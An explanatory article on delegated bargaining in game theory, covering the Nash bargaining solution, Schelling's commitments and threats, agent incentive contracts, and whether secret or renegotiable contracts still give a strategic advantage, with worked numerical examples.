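# Bargaining and making threats through agents: the principal-agent problem in delegated negotiation

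## What is delegated bargaining?

Delegated bargaining is negotiation in which at least one side has someone else negotiate for it. Clients use lawyers, governments use diplomats, and authors use literary agents. The party with the stake in the outcome is the principal, and whoever negotiates for the principal is the agent. Economists use both words more widely. Ross (1973) counted a relationship as agency whenever one party acts for or represents another in some domain of decisions, which also includes employees and elected governments. The agent may now also be a program. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) looked at people delegating negotiations to agents built on language models.

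### A seller, a buyer and a price

Suppose a seller owns a good that is worth nothing to her, and a buyer values it at 100. Each may negotiate in person or send an agent. Any price between 0 and 100 leaves both better off, and their total gain from a deal, called the surplus, is 100. If the talks fail, each gains 0. What each side gets without an agreement is the disagreement point, which economists also call the threat point. Each side's opponent is whoever it negotiates with, whether a principal or an agent.

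A seller and a buyer both want a deal, but they want different prices. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the logic of the situation cannot determine the price. At any price they might agree on, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it.

The mathematician John Nash had already proposed a definite answer. The Nash bargaining solution, which Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out, is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Write p for the price, s for what the seller gets without a deal and b for what the buyer gets without one. The solution is the price that maximises

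(p − s) × (100 − p − b)

With s and b both at 0, this is p × (100 − p). The product is 2,100 at a price of 30 and 2,400 at a price of 40, and it peaks at 2,500 when the price is 50.

Why multiply the gains instead of adding them? In this example the sum is 100 at every price, so it cannot pick one out. Nash had a more general reason. He began with conditions that a reasonable solution should meet:

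- The bargainers never settle on one deal when another would be better for both.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.
- If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it.

He then proved that only the deal with the highest product meets all of them. Nash measures preferences in utility, a numerical scale with arbitrary units, so he can rescale both sides' gains until that deal gives each side exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the (1, 1) deal would have a product above 1, and Nash counts lotteries as deals. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which (1, 1) is the best equal split. The bargainers would choose (1, 1) from the larger set, so by the condition about shorter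 lists they also choose it from the real one.

When money can change hands freely, as it can here, the solution gives both sides the same money profit. In Nash's barter example, by contrast, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, and no other swap gives a higher product of the two gains.

### Moving the disagreement point

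For any disagreement point that leaves room for a deal, the solution to the seller and buyer's problem is

p = (100 + s − b) / 2

Suppose the seller would get 20 from a scrap dealer if the talks collapsed. Then s is 20, 80 remains to share, and each side gains 40 over its disagreement payoff, so the price rises from 50 to 60. If instead the buyer has a fallback worth 20, the price falls to 40. The price moves in a party's favor by half of any improvement in that party's fallback.

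This gives both sides a reason to improve their fallbacks before the talks begin. Kirstein (2009), in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, derives the same rule for a sum of 1 and notes that such an investment is worthwhile whenever it costs less than the extra share it brings. A seller who spends 5 on lining up the scrap dealer, for example, gains 10 on the price. Kirstein adds that the investment works only if it is irrevocable.

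Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, distinguishes what a party receives if events beyond anyone's control end the talks from an outside offer that the party is free to take at any time. Payoffs after an uncontrolled breakdown shift the price in the way just described. An outside offer does so only if it beats the deal already on the table. If the scrap dealer's 20 is a standing offer, the buyer can ignore it, because the seller would be foolish to give up 50 for it. A standing offer of 60 would raise the price only to 60, although the formula with s at 60 would give 80. Anyone using the formula therefore first needs to know whether the party would really act on the fallback.

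Nash also assumes that the two sides are equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Real bargainers often are not, and other differences, such as how impatient each side is, also affect the outcome. In Muthoo's example, a house is worth £50,000 to its owner and £70,000 to a buyer. If the two are equally impatient, they will probably agree on £60,000, but a buyer who desperately needs somewhere to live may pay £69,000.

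### The two relationships that delegation creates

Once the seller sends an agent, she has to consider whether the agent will serve her and how sending this particular agent changes what she gets from the buyer. The first question is about the relationship between principal and agent, and the second is about the relationship between agent and opponent.

Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, observe that most economic work on principals and agents leaves out the agent's game with outsiders. Work in Schelling's tradition concentrates on that game but has paid little attention to how it interacts with the agent's failings. In Cai and Cont's example of a car dealership, the owner worries about whether the sales managers are working hard, but the owner's pay scheme also affects how they bargain with customers, and so the price of the cars.

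The standard difficulties between principal and agent are moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot observe what the agent does after taking the job. The agent may, for example, skip tedious research on a customer that would have strengthened the seller's bargaining position. Adverse selection arises when the principal cannot observe what kind of agent she is hiring, and so may choose someone who is unsuited to the work or finds effort unusually burdensome. In Cai and Cont's model, the seller sees only the revenue that comes back. If her agent returns with 40, she cannot tell whether the agent was lazy or unsuited to the job, or whether the buyer valued the good at 80. Economists call the resulting losses, and the money spent on preventing them, agency costs.

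When a principal delegates bargaining, the agent decides whether to accept or refuse an offer. In Kirstein's model, the agent's gain therefore replaces the principal's in the Nash product. Suppose the seller pays her agent 10% of the price, and nothing if there is no deal. At price p, the agent gains p/10 and the product is p/10 × (100 − p), which still peaks at p = 50. The buyer pays the same price as under self-representation, where the seller negotiates for herself or through an agent with exactly her own preferences. But the seller keeps only 45, because 5 goes to the agent.

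In this model, then, a plain commission gives the seller no advantage over the opponent. The seller needs either another reason to hire an agent or a different contract.

### Commitments, threats, promises and warnings

Much of an agent's work in a negotiation is making statements about the future, such as what the principal will never accept or what will happen if the other side refuses. People commonly call many of these statements threats. Bargaining theorists use finer distinctions, most of which come from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

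A commitment is an arrangement made in advance that removes or penalises one's own later options. In an example from Schelling's 1956 essay, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and nobody can undo it, she must take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by restricting his own options. Schelling also points out that the seller may try to undo the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

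A threat is a declared intention to harm the opponent, usually while also harming oneself, unless the opponent complies. Unlike the buyer's bet, which fixes his own action, a threat fixes a response to what the other side does. In the running example, the seller might announce that she will smash the good unless the buyer pays 80. If he refuses and she smashes it, she loses the 50 he would still have paid. According to Schelling, the mark of a true threat is that the speaker would plainly prefer not to carry it out when the time comes.

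Schelling suggests calling the statement a warning if the speaker would want to act anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is normally a warning, while saying you will shoot him is a threat. The seller gives a warning when she says that she will sell to a neighbour who has offered 70 unless the buyer matches it. She needs no commitment to make that true, but it is hard to prove, since a seller with no such neighbour can say the same thing.

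Promises are harder to define. Schelling first considers defining a promise as a commitment that the other party welcomes, then prefers to define it as one that the other party can enforce or waive. If the seller offers a year of free repairs in return for 80 today, she will not want to do the repairs once she has the money, so the buyer needs a way to enforce the promise. Threats often depend on promises. The seller's threat to smash the good fails if the buyer expects her to smash it even after he pays. For the same reason, Schelling notes, a government that wants spies to reveal themselves has to promise immunity to those who come forward as well as threaten to pursue the rest relentlessly.

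A threat or promise is credible if whoever must carry it out would do so when the time came. Muthoo's example of an empty threat is an employee on £65,001 a year who tells the boss that another firm has offered £65,000 and threatens to quit unless given a raise. The boss can refuse, because the employee would take a pay cut by leaving.

Making a threat more severe doesn't help if the threat isn't credible. Muthoo imagines a corrupt policeman who has caught a thief with a stolen million dollars. In Muthoo's analysis, the two split the money equally however long the prison sentence, because reporting the thief would leave the policeman with nothing, so his threat to do it isn't credible. If a failure to agree led automatically to a report, the penalty would be part of the thief's disagreement payoff, and a heavier one would increase the bribe.

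Schelling argues that, contrary to a common view, a threat does not have to hurt its target more than the person who makes it. A driver can deter another by threatening to smash a new car into the other's old one, provided that the other driver believes it. The threat depends on whether the person making it has arranged things so that they will have no better choice later than to carry it out. When an agent negotiates, that person may be the agent rather than the principal.

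### Ordinary reasons and a strategic one

Harvard's Program on Negotiation lists three situations in which a business negotiator does better by sending an agent.

The most familiar reason to delegate is a lack of skill or knowledge. A scientist seeking investors for a start-up would probably benefit from a lawyer who knows how such deals work, and someone who has never sold a house may prefer an estate agent to handle the bidders. Nash's assumption of equal skill fails here, and a commission of 5 is worth paying if the agent gets 65 from a buyer who would have talked the seller down to 40.

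People also use agents because of time and distance. A writer in California who has never dealt with commercial publishers can use a literary agent in New York. An agent can also handle only part of a negotiation. The Program on Negotiation's *When You Shouldn't Go It Alone* describes a chief executive who might use one to contact overseas investors, explore what they want and help her work out her own interests.

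Agents can also provide emotional distance. A representative may keep talks businesslike between parties that have clashed before, such as a company and its workforce after a long, bitter contract dispute, or warring factions that need a cease-fire.

In all these cases the ideal agent would want exactly what the principal wants and be better placed to get it. The strategic reason for delegation is different. Schelling pointed out that an agent can make a firm position believable, either because nobody can change the agent's instructions in time or because the agent has incentives of its own. The seller in the example would accept 50 rather than lose the sale, and the buyer knows it. If she sends an agent who would walk out rather than take less than 80, and the buyer knows that too, he must either pay 80 or go without.

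## Why send a negotiator who wants something different from you?

Schelling starts from the idea that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. When each side would rather concede than lose the deal, the side that visibly can't concede does better. Money, intelligence and skill in debate don't necessarily help with that and can even be a handicap. In one of Schelling's examples, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Countries may also give foreign aid to a government too weak to collect taxes when they would refuse it to a stronger one.

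Most negotiators find it hard to make themselves unable to concede, but they can do it by giving an agent fixed instructions. Suppose a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house, and the board can't meet again for several months. The owner can argue, but the agent has no power to pay more. American diplomats are in a similar position if Congress has fixed their terms by law and won't reconvene in time to change them. Union officials sometimes make it hard for themselves to concede. If they want $2 an hour and expect the company to offer $1.60, they may persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less than $2. After that, they can't settle for less without losing their jobs or control of the members.

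An agent's own incentives can have the same effect. Schelling's example is car insurance. When a private citizen tries to settle out of court after an accident, a threat to sue is not very convincing. The insurance company can make the same threat more effectively, because it will have to settle many other accidents and needs to protect its reputation.

Both methods depend on the opponent knowing about the arrangement. Otherwise, the principal gives up flexibility and gains nothing. We assume for now that the opponent can see the agent's contract and that nobody can change it.

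### Paying the agent only for a high price

The simplest way to give an agent different incentives is a target contract, which pays the agent only if the deal reaches a set price. Suppose the seller in the running example promises her agent 1 if the price is at least 90. The agent then has no reason to accept 89, and a small penalty for selling below the target would give the agent a reason to refuse. The buyer values the good at 100, so he does better to pay 90 and gain 10 than to go without. The seller keeps 89 after paying her agent, compared with 50 if she had negotiated for herself.

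The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, also gives a price of 90. The agent gains 0 at any price below 90 and 1 at any price of 90 or more. The product is therefore 0 below 90 and 100 − p from 90 upwards, where it falls as the price p rises.

A seller who knows that the buyer values the good at 100 could set the target just below 100 and take almost all the gain from the trade. But sellers often don't know how much the buyer values the good. If the value is only 85, a target of 90 prevents the sale, even though both sides would have gained from any price between 0 and 85.

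Cai and Cont studied a seller who knows only how likely each possible valuation is. She sets a minimum price and pays her agent a commission on sales above it. In one of their numerical examples, the agent and the buyer fail to reach a deal 39% of the time, which wastes about 16% of the total surplus. The seller still expects to earn over 65% more than if she ignored the strategic value of the contract, because the higher prices more than make up for the lost sales.

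Cai and Cont suggest that American car dealers do something similar. Dealers typically pay their salespeople a share of the profit above a car's invoice price, so a salesperson has no reason to sell below that price. The dealer could still make money on some of those sales, because rebates and other payments from the manufacturer bring the car's cost substantially below the invoice price.

A less drastic method is to pay the agent for failing. A plain commission of 10% leaves the price at 50, but suppose the seller also promises her agent 5 if the talks collapse. At price p, the agent now gains only p/10 − 5 from a deal, so the Nash product is

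(p/10 − 5) × (100 − p)

This peaks at a price of 75. The agent earns 7.5, the seller keeps 67.5, and she doesn't owe the failure payment because the talks succeed. With a commission of 5% and a failure payment of 4, the price rises to 90 and the seller keeps 85.5. *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein, 2024) shows that the best contract of this kind combines a small commission with a large failure payment. It works because the agent's fallback, rather than the seller's, determines how hard the agent bargains.

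### When the buyer does the same

The buyer can also use a target contract. Suppose he pays his agent 1 only if the price is at most 10. If the seller negotiates for herself, she must choose between 10 and nothing, so she takes 10. But if she sends an agent with a target of 90, no price satisfies both contracts, so there is no deal and the principals lose a surplus of 100.

The table gives each principal's gain after paying any agent, with the seller's gain first.

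| | Buyer negotiates for himself | Buyer's agent has a ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller negotiates for herself | 50, 50 | 10, 89 |
| Seller's agent has a target of 90 | 89, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each side wants to be the only one with a tough agent. But if the opponent already has one, it's better to go without and get 10 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Whoever hires a tough agent first, and makes sure the other side knows, gets 89.

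Hiring a tough agent can backfire when both sides act before hearing from each other. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, where each letter binds its writer once signed. If their letters cross in the post, they may have committed themselves to incompatible prices. In the example above, if the two sides choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each hires a tough agent with a probability of about 80%. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The talks then fail about 63% of the time, and each side gains about 18 on average, compared with 50 if neither had hired an agent.

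### Choosing a bolder agent

A principal can also gain by choosing an agent with a different attitude to risk, without setting a fixed target. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie of size 1. The first gets a share x and has utility x^a, and the second gets the rest and has utility (1 − x)^b. A smaller exponent means a more cautious agent. An agent with an exponent of 1 values a coin toss for the whole pie as much as half the pie for certain. An agent with an exponent of 0.5 values the same toss only as much as a quarter of the pie for certain, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.5, which is the square root of 0.25.

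If both agents get zero when the talks fail, the Nash solution maximises

x^a × (1 − x)^b

Taking logarithms turns this into a ln x + b ln(1 − x), which is highest where a/x = b/(1 − x). Solving for x gives

x = a / (a + b)

When two principals, each with an exponent of 0.5, negotiate for themselves, each gets half. If one instead sends an agent with an exponent of 1, that principal's share rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. For the seller, this would raise the price from 50 to about 67.

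Boldness gets an agent a larger share of the pie. At an equal split, losing one hundredth of the pie would reduce the bold agent's utility by about 2%, but the cautious opponent's by only about 1%. Moving that hundredth to the bold agent therefore increases the Nash product. Further transfers also increase it until the bold agent has two-thirds of the pie, where another hundredth is worth about 1.5% of utility to each of them.

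The other principal can respond by also sending an agent with an exponent of 1, which returns each side to one half. Unlike agents with incompatible target contracts, the two bold agents still reach a deal, but the principals have gained nothing and may have to pay their agents. Neither can safely go back to negotiating in person, because a cautious principal facing a bold agent gets only a third.

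Bold agents do make a lasting difference when one principal is more cautious than the other. Someone with an exponent of 0.5 who negotiates in person against someone with an exponent of 1 gets a third of the pie. The cautious principal can get half by hiring an agent with an exponent of 1.

### Pretending to be bold

The same mathematics applies to people who negotiate for themselves and misrepresent their attitude to risk. Crawford and Varian (1979) analysed this problem in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that, under the Nash solution, each side does best to claim as little risk aversion as its known preferences allow, whatever the other side claims. When there is a single good to divide, both sides claim to be risk-neutral (an exponent of 1) and split it equally, so their real attitudes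 to risk don't affect the outcome.

Schelling points out that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so a bargainer who wants to convince the opponent of a limit should try to make the limit real. A cautious person who claims to be bold may give themselves away, so hiring an agent who really is bold has an advantage over lying.

The exponent stops at 1 because Crawford and Varian's result depends on ruling out people who enjoy risk. If one agent has an exponent of 2 and the other has an exponent of 1, no division of the pie suits both as well as a coin toss for all of it, so the simple formula no longer applies. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, reports that Burtraw extended the analysis to a broader class of utility functions in 1992 and found several equilibria instead of one.

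In *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, Gómez (2003) works through a case that amounts to a cautious bargainer, with a utility exponent of 0.5, facing one with an exponent of 1. If both are honest, the cautious bargainer gets a third. If they can lie but can't claim to enjoy risk, the cautious bargainer gets half. If they can claim anything, the cautious bargainer's share in an efficient equilibrium can be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

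That range arises because, in Gómez's model, a coin toss decides who gets everything if the bargainers' claims are together too bold for the Nash solution to apply. The coin toss is worth a quarter of the pie to the cautious bargainer and half to the other, so neither will settle for less than that. Gómez also finds that moving first becomes an advantage, because whoever can commit to a claim first can choose the equilibrium that suits them best.

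Principals may also fail to convey their instructions accurately. Burtraw modelled this in *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (1993) and found a single equilibrium using numerical methods. As the errors become very small, this equilibrium approaches one of the many that exist when instructions are perfect. But while there are errors, the agents sometimes fail to agree, and the dispute has to go to arbitration or some other procedure.

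### Can both principals gain?

When both sides send bold agents to divide a single pie, the effects cancel out, but with several things to divide, both principals can end up worse off. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studied principals who choose their negotiators at the same time. In a leading case, there is a single equilibrium in which both principals choose negotiators with tastes unlike their own, unless the principals have identical tastes. One principal may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. According to Segendorff, Jones's main finding is that the principals can never both do better than they would by representing themselves.

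The principals can't both gain by sending agents, because agents can only choose from the same deals the principals could have reached themselves. If the principals negotiate for themselves, the Nash solution already gives them an efficient deal, meaning that no other available deal is better for both.

To see how both can lose, suppose two principals are dividing a crate of apples and a crate of pears. (The numbers are illustrative, not Jones's.) One prefers apples and has a utility of A^0.8 × P^0.2, where A and P are their shares of the apples and pears. The other has the opposite tastes. If they negotiate for themselves, the formula a/(a + b) applies to each fruit separately, so each gets 80% of their favourite and 20% of the other, for a utility of about 0.61.

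Now suppose the apple lover sends an agent with exponents of 0.6 for apples and 0.4 for pears. This agent seems to care a lot about pears, so it needs more of them in return for giving up apples. The agent comes back with 75% of the apples and 33% of the pears. The apple lover's utility rises to about 0.64, while the pear lover's falls to about 0.55.

The pear lover has the same incentive. In equilibrium, both principals send agents with exponents of two-thirds for the principal's favourite fruit and one-third for the other. Each principal then gets two-thirds of their favourite fruit and one-third of the other, for a utility of about 0.58. Both would have been better off negotiating in person, because the agents trade too little of the fruit their principals don't much want.

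Chatterjee and Saha (2013), in *Bilateral delegation in wage and employment bargaining in monopoly*, reach a similar conclusion about negotiations over pay and jobs. In their model, when both sides delegate, the surplus shrinks so much that they can't both gain.

In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Fershtman, Judd and Kalai seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They proved that if everyone knows the agents' contracts, every Pareto optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium when agents play it. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's plan is a best response at every stage, so nobody relies on an empty threat.

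The two results are compatible, partly because they start from different situations. Fershtman and colleagues illustrate theirs with a Cournot duopoly, a market where two firms each decide how much to produce. Without agents, the firms produce more than would maximise their combined profit, so both could gain. In Jones's model, the deal without agents is already efficient.

In Jones's model, principals choose agents by their tastes, while Fershtman and colleagues let principals use a broad class of contracts, including target contracts that pay only for a particular result. Suppose the seller's agent gets paid only if the price is at least 60, and the buyer's agent only if it is at most 60. Both agents get paid only if the price is exactly 60, and neither principal can gain by making their own contract stricter, because then there would be no deal. A pair of contracts set at 40 would work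 just as well. The result therefore shows that agents can secure any efficient outcome, but not which one the principals should choose.

Even within the same kind of market, the outcome depends heavily on which contracts are available. Segendorff notes that Fershtman and Judd studied a Cournot market in 1987 in which owners could reward managers only for profits and sales. The owners encouraged their managers to sell aggressively, and both firms earned lower profits than they would have without delegation. With a broader choice of contracts, the same kind of market can produce cooperation.

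Cai and Cont list the conditions behind the more optimistic result. Every principal must be able to hire an agent, the contracts must be visible and impossible to renegotiate, and there must be no agency problems. These conditions are hard to meet in an ordinary negotiation.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't delegate as the theory predicts. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) reports an experiment in which owners in a duopoly could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. Owners rarely added the bonus, although in theory they should have. Their choice was sensible, because an aggressive agent is useful only if the opponent gives way, and managers didn't behave as the theory assumes when the two firms had different contracts.

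### Agents with unpredictable limits

A principal can gain by sending an agent who is known to be tough, but an agent can also win concessions if the opponent doesn't know how tough the agent is. *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining* (Konrad and Thum, 2020) studies a buyer and a seller who know each other's valuations but can hand their decisions to agents with unpredictable preferences. On average, these agents want the same thing as their principals.

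Suppose the seller can make a single final offer and the buyer's limit is 100. If the buyer decides for himself, she asks for just under 100 and he gains almost nothing. If he hands the decision to an agent whose limit is equally likely to be 70 or 130, the seller can ask for 70 and be sure of a sale, or ask for 130 and succeed half the time, which is worth 65 on average. She therefore asks for 70, and the buyer gains 30, although his agent's average limit is still 100.

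The buyer can make his agent's limit too uncertain. If the limit is equally likely to be 60 or 140, the seller does better to ask for 140, which brings in 70 on average, than to settle for a certain 60. Half the time there is no deal, and the other half the agent pays 140 for something worth only 100 to the buyer. The buyer can safely vary the limit by at most about 33 in either direction from 100.

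The seller can also use an unpredictable agent. Suppose hers is equally likely to act as if the good were worth 40 to keep or as if it were worth paying 40 to get rid of. An agent who acts as if the good is worth keeping gains only 30 by asking for 70 but 45 on average by asking for 130, so he asks for 130. The other kind of agent still asks for 70. If the buyer keeps his own agent's limits at 70 and 130, the talks now fail a quarter of the time. He does better to narrow the limits to about 80 and 120, because both kinds of seller's agent then ask for 80 and the deal always goes through. The seller thus recovers 10 of the 30 she lost.

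Konrad and Thum find a large set of equilibria in which the unpredictable agents don't make a deal any less likely and the buyer does better than he would without delegation. But Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, note that Konrad and Thum also found equilibria in which the talks may fail.

Lamprecht and Thum applied the idea to governments negotiating over a public good, such as climate protection. A government can create uncertainty by sending someone without a track record, because the other side can't tell how much political damage that person would suffer by signing. In their model, the two sides always reach an agreement, but they provide less of the public good than would be best for them jointly. The side making the offer has to compensate the other side's agent for the political damage each unit might cause, so it proposes a smaller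 project.

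## Does the advantage survive if instructions are secret or can be changed?

The tough agents described so far succeed because the opponent can see their contracts and nobody can rewrite them. Real negotiators can rarely count on either condition. A buyer doesn't normally see the seller's agreement with her lawyer, and the seller can phone her lawyer with new instructions during the talks. An opponent has no obvious reason to respond to a contract he can't see, and a contract that the principal can quietly replace doesn't seem to bind anyone.

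### A game with two prices

In an ultimatum game, one side makes a single offer, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a version with only two possible offers. If the seller makes the offer, she can ask a high price, which gives her 5 and the buyer 1, or a low price, which gives her 1 and the buyer 5.

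If the buyer decides for himself, the seller asks the high price and he accepts, because 1 is better than nothing. He would like to threaten to refuse. If she believed him, she would ask the low price, since 1 is better than nothing for her too. But she knows he would still accept the high price, so the threat is not credible.

Now suppose the buyer can hire an agent. A tough contract pays the agent 0.5 for refusing the high price or accepting the low one, and nothing otherwise. Drawing it up costs the buyer another 0.5. If the seller can see this contract and nobody can change it, she knows the agent will refuse the high price, so she asks the low one. The buyer ends up with 4 after these costs, instead of 1.

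Next, suppose the seller can see that she is dealing with an agent but can't see the contract. The agent might have a weak contract, which pays 0.5 for accepting either price. The low price earns her 1 for certain. The high price earns her 5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, so she does better to ask the high price unless she thinks a tough contract is at least 80% likely. If she asks the high price, a buyer with a tough agent gets no deal and loses 1. He would have done better to accept the high price himself.

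Finally, suppose the seller can see the tough contract, but the buyer can change it after hearing her offer. She asks the high price anyway. If the agent refuses, the buyer owes him a fee of 0.5 and gets nothing in return. The buyer can instead offer the agent 0.75 to accept, which leaves the buyer with 0.25 rather than a loss of 0.5. The agent also earns more, so both want the change, and the seller can safely ignore the contract.

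### What a secret contract can't do

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, generalized the objection about secrecy by showing that if the opponent can't see the contract, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with agents as without them. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's plan is a best response to the other's. If a game has only one equilibrium outcome, secret delegation can't change it.

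The opponent can't react to a contract she can't see. The principal will therefore write one that makes the agent respond to whatever the opponent is going to do in the way that best serves the principal's own interests. The opponent can work this out, so she behaves as if she faced the principal.

In a made-up example, two firms each choose how much to produce. The market price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. In the only Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one owner publicly commits a manager to making 6 units, the rival does best to cut back to 3, and the first firm's profit rises to 18. But if the owner gives the same instruction secretly, the rival still makes 4, so the price falls to 2 and the first firm's profit falls to 12. This is a serious problem for the theory that owners use sales bonuses to intimidate competitors,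 unless the competitors can find out about the bonuses.

Katz's result holds only if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, terms that a principal includes purely to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent in dealings with others. For example, if everyone knows that salespeople won't work without a commission, a customer can guess much about how a salesperson is paid without reading the contract.

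### Threats that never have to be carried out

Katz's result also allows some empty threats to work. In the game with two prices, the low price is a Nash equilibrium outcome. If the buyer plans to refuse the high price, the seller's best response is to ask the low price. If she asks the low price, he has no reason to change his plan because he never has to carry it out. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because the buyer wouldn't actually refuse the high price. An agent with a tough contract would refuse it, so the objection doesn't apply when the buyer delegates.

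If the seller is going to ask the low price, the buyer has no reason to secretly give his agent a weak contract, because weak and tough agents both accept that price and cost the same. He regrets a tough contract only if she asks the high price. There are therefore two equilibria. In one, the buyer hires a tough agent and the seller asks the low price. In the other, he hires nobody because he expects her to assume that any agent is weak.

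The same reasoning shows why secrecy undermines promises more than threats, because a successful promise has to be kept, while a successful threat never has to be carried out. Suppose the seller promises a year of free repairs and tells the buyer that her agent's contract rewards doing them. If the buyer pays without seeing the contract, she is better off having written one that rewards the agent for skipping the repairs. He knows this, so he doesn't believe the promise. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, make the general point that a secret contract can lead an agent to act against the principal's interests only in situations that don't arise in equilibrium.

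Fershtman and Kalai's *Unobserved Delegation* (1997) describes cases in which secret delegation helps even though the players could have acted for themselves. The benefit depends partly on whether the principal pays the agent by results or gives the agent a strategy to follow, whether the game is repeated, and how likely the opponent is to find out about the contract.

A tough agent can still help the buyer if the seller has only a moderate chance of discovering the agent's contract. Suppose she has a 50% chance of seeing it and asks the high price whenever she can't. With a tough agent, the buyer gets 4 if she sees the contract and loses 1 if she doesn't, for an average of 1.5, compared with the 1 he would get by bargaining in person. With these numbers, he gains from a tough agent as long as the chance of discovery is above 40%.

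### What the seller can infer from meeting an agent

Koçkesen and Ok went further and argued that a buyer in this position should be expected to delegate even if the seller cannot see the contract. Their argument relies on the seller knowing that he has paid for an agent. A weak agent who accepts the high price leaves him with nothing after costs, when he could have had 1 by negotiating in person. Only a tough agent could make the expense worthwhile, so a seller who reasons this way asks the low price.

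This reasoning, which treats a player's earlier costly choice as a clue to their plans, is called forward induction. It works here because the agent costs something. If agents were free, a buyer would lose nothing by sending a weak one, so the seller would learn little from meeting an agent.

Koçkesen and Ok proved a version of this for a large class of games in which players take turns and only one of them can delegate. Suppose such a game has a Nash equilibrium in which that player does better than without an agent and the opponent behaves sensibly at every point. If agents are cheap enough, the player will hire one and benefit from it.

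In a market where one firm chooses its output before the other, for example, the firm that moves second usually has a reason to delegate. With the prices used above, the leader would make 6 units and the follower 3, for profits of 18 and 9. If the follower hires an agent who will flood the market with 12 units when the leader makes more than 2, the leader does best to make 2. The follower then makes 5, and their profits are 10 and 25. The leader can't see the agent's contract, but can try to infer its terms from the follower's decision to hire an agent.

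The argument requires the opponent to infer from the presence of an agent that the contract is tough. A seller who unexpectedly meets an agent might instead decide that the buyer hired one by mistake, which gives her no reason to expect a tough contract. Koçkesen and Ok reply that hiring someone takes time and effort, so people don't usually do it by accident. That is reasonable for a lawyer or a manager, but it doesn't establish that real opponents will draw the right conclusion. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that an earlier experiment on forward induction, in a different game, gave mixed results. A buyer might also have an ordinary reason for using an agent, such as a lack of time, and then the seller can't infer much about the contract from the hiring.

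### When both sides have secret contracts

Koçkesen later extended the analysis to games where both players can hire agents. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) shows that secret contracts can sustain any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could hold them to.

Delegation can therefore help both principals if they would otherwise reach an inefficient outcome. But as with the visible contracts Fershtman, Judd and Kalai studied, the result doesn't identify which outcome the players will reach.

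Secret contracts can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. In the earlier example, the buyer values the good at 100, and the seller can now ask any whole-number price. Neither side can guarantee itself more than 0, because the buyer can refuse every offer and the seller can ask for 100. For any price from 1 to 99, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the seller asks exactly that price and the buyer plans to refuse anything higher. If agents cost next to nothing, secret contracts can sustain all of these prices. The theory therefore rules out almost no price when the parties use agents, although it predicts about 99 or 100 when they bargain directly.

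The forward induction argument is also weaker when both sides can delegate. Koçkesen and Ok report that, under some further conditions, at least one principal will hire an agent if either could gain from a commitment. This result does not establish which principal will hire one or who will benefit.

### Changing the contract after the offer

All these results about secret contracts assume that nobody can change the contracts once the opponent has acted. Koçkesen and Ok say that their result depends on this assumption. If the principal and agent have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost, delegation cannot commit anyone, whether or not the opponent can see the contract.

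A threat useful for commitment usually harms the principal and agent jointly if they carry it out. In the game with two prices, refusing the high price loses them a gain of 1 that they could have shared. Whenever the threat fails to deter the seller, the principal and agent therefore have a reason to cancel it, and she can predict that they will.

A small obstacle may be enough to stop the buyer and agent from changing the contract. Suppose it costs 1 to draw up a contract and another 1 to replace it. Cancelling the threat gains at most 1, which is no more than the cost of replacing the contract. The buyer can still profit, because he pays 1 for the first contract and 0.5 to the agent to gain 5. The agent may also be out of reach, as in closed-door talks, or a third party may enforce the original terms.

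*Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sakovics, 2001) is about changeable contracts in bargaining. In other work, economists have found several conditions under which a changeable contract can still commit an agent, and Gerratana and Koçkesen describe three of the earlier studies.

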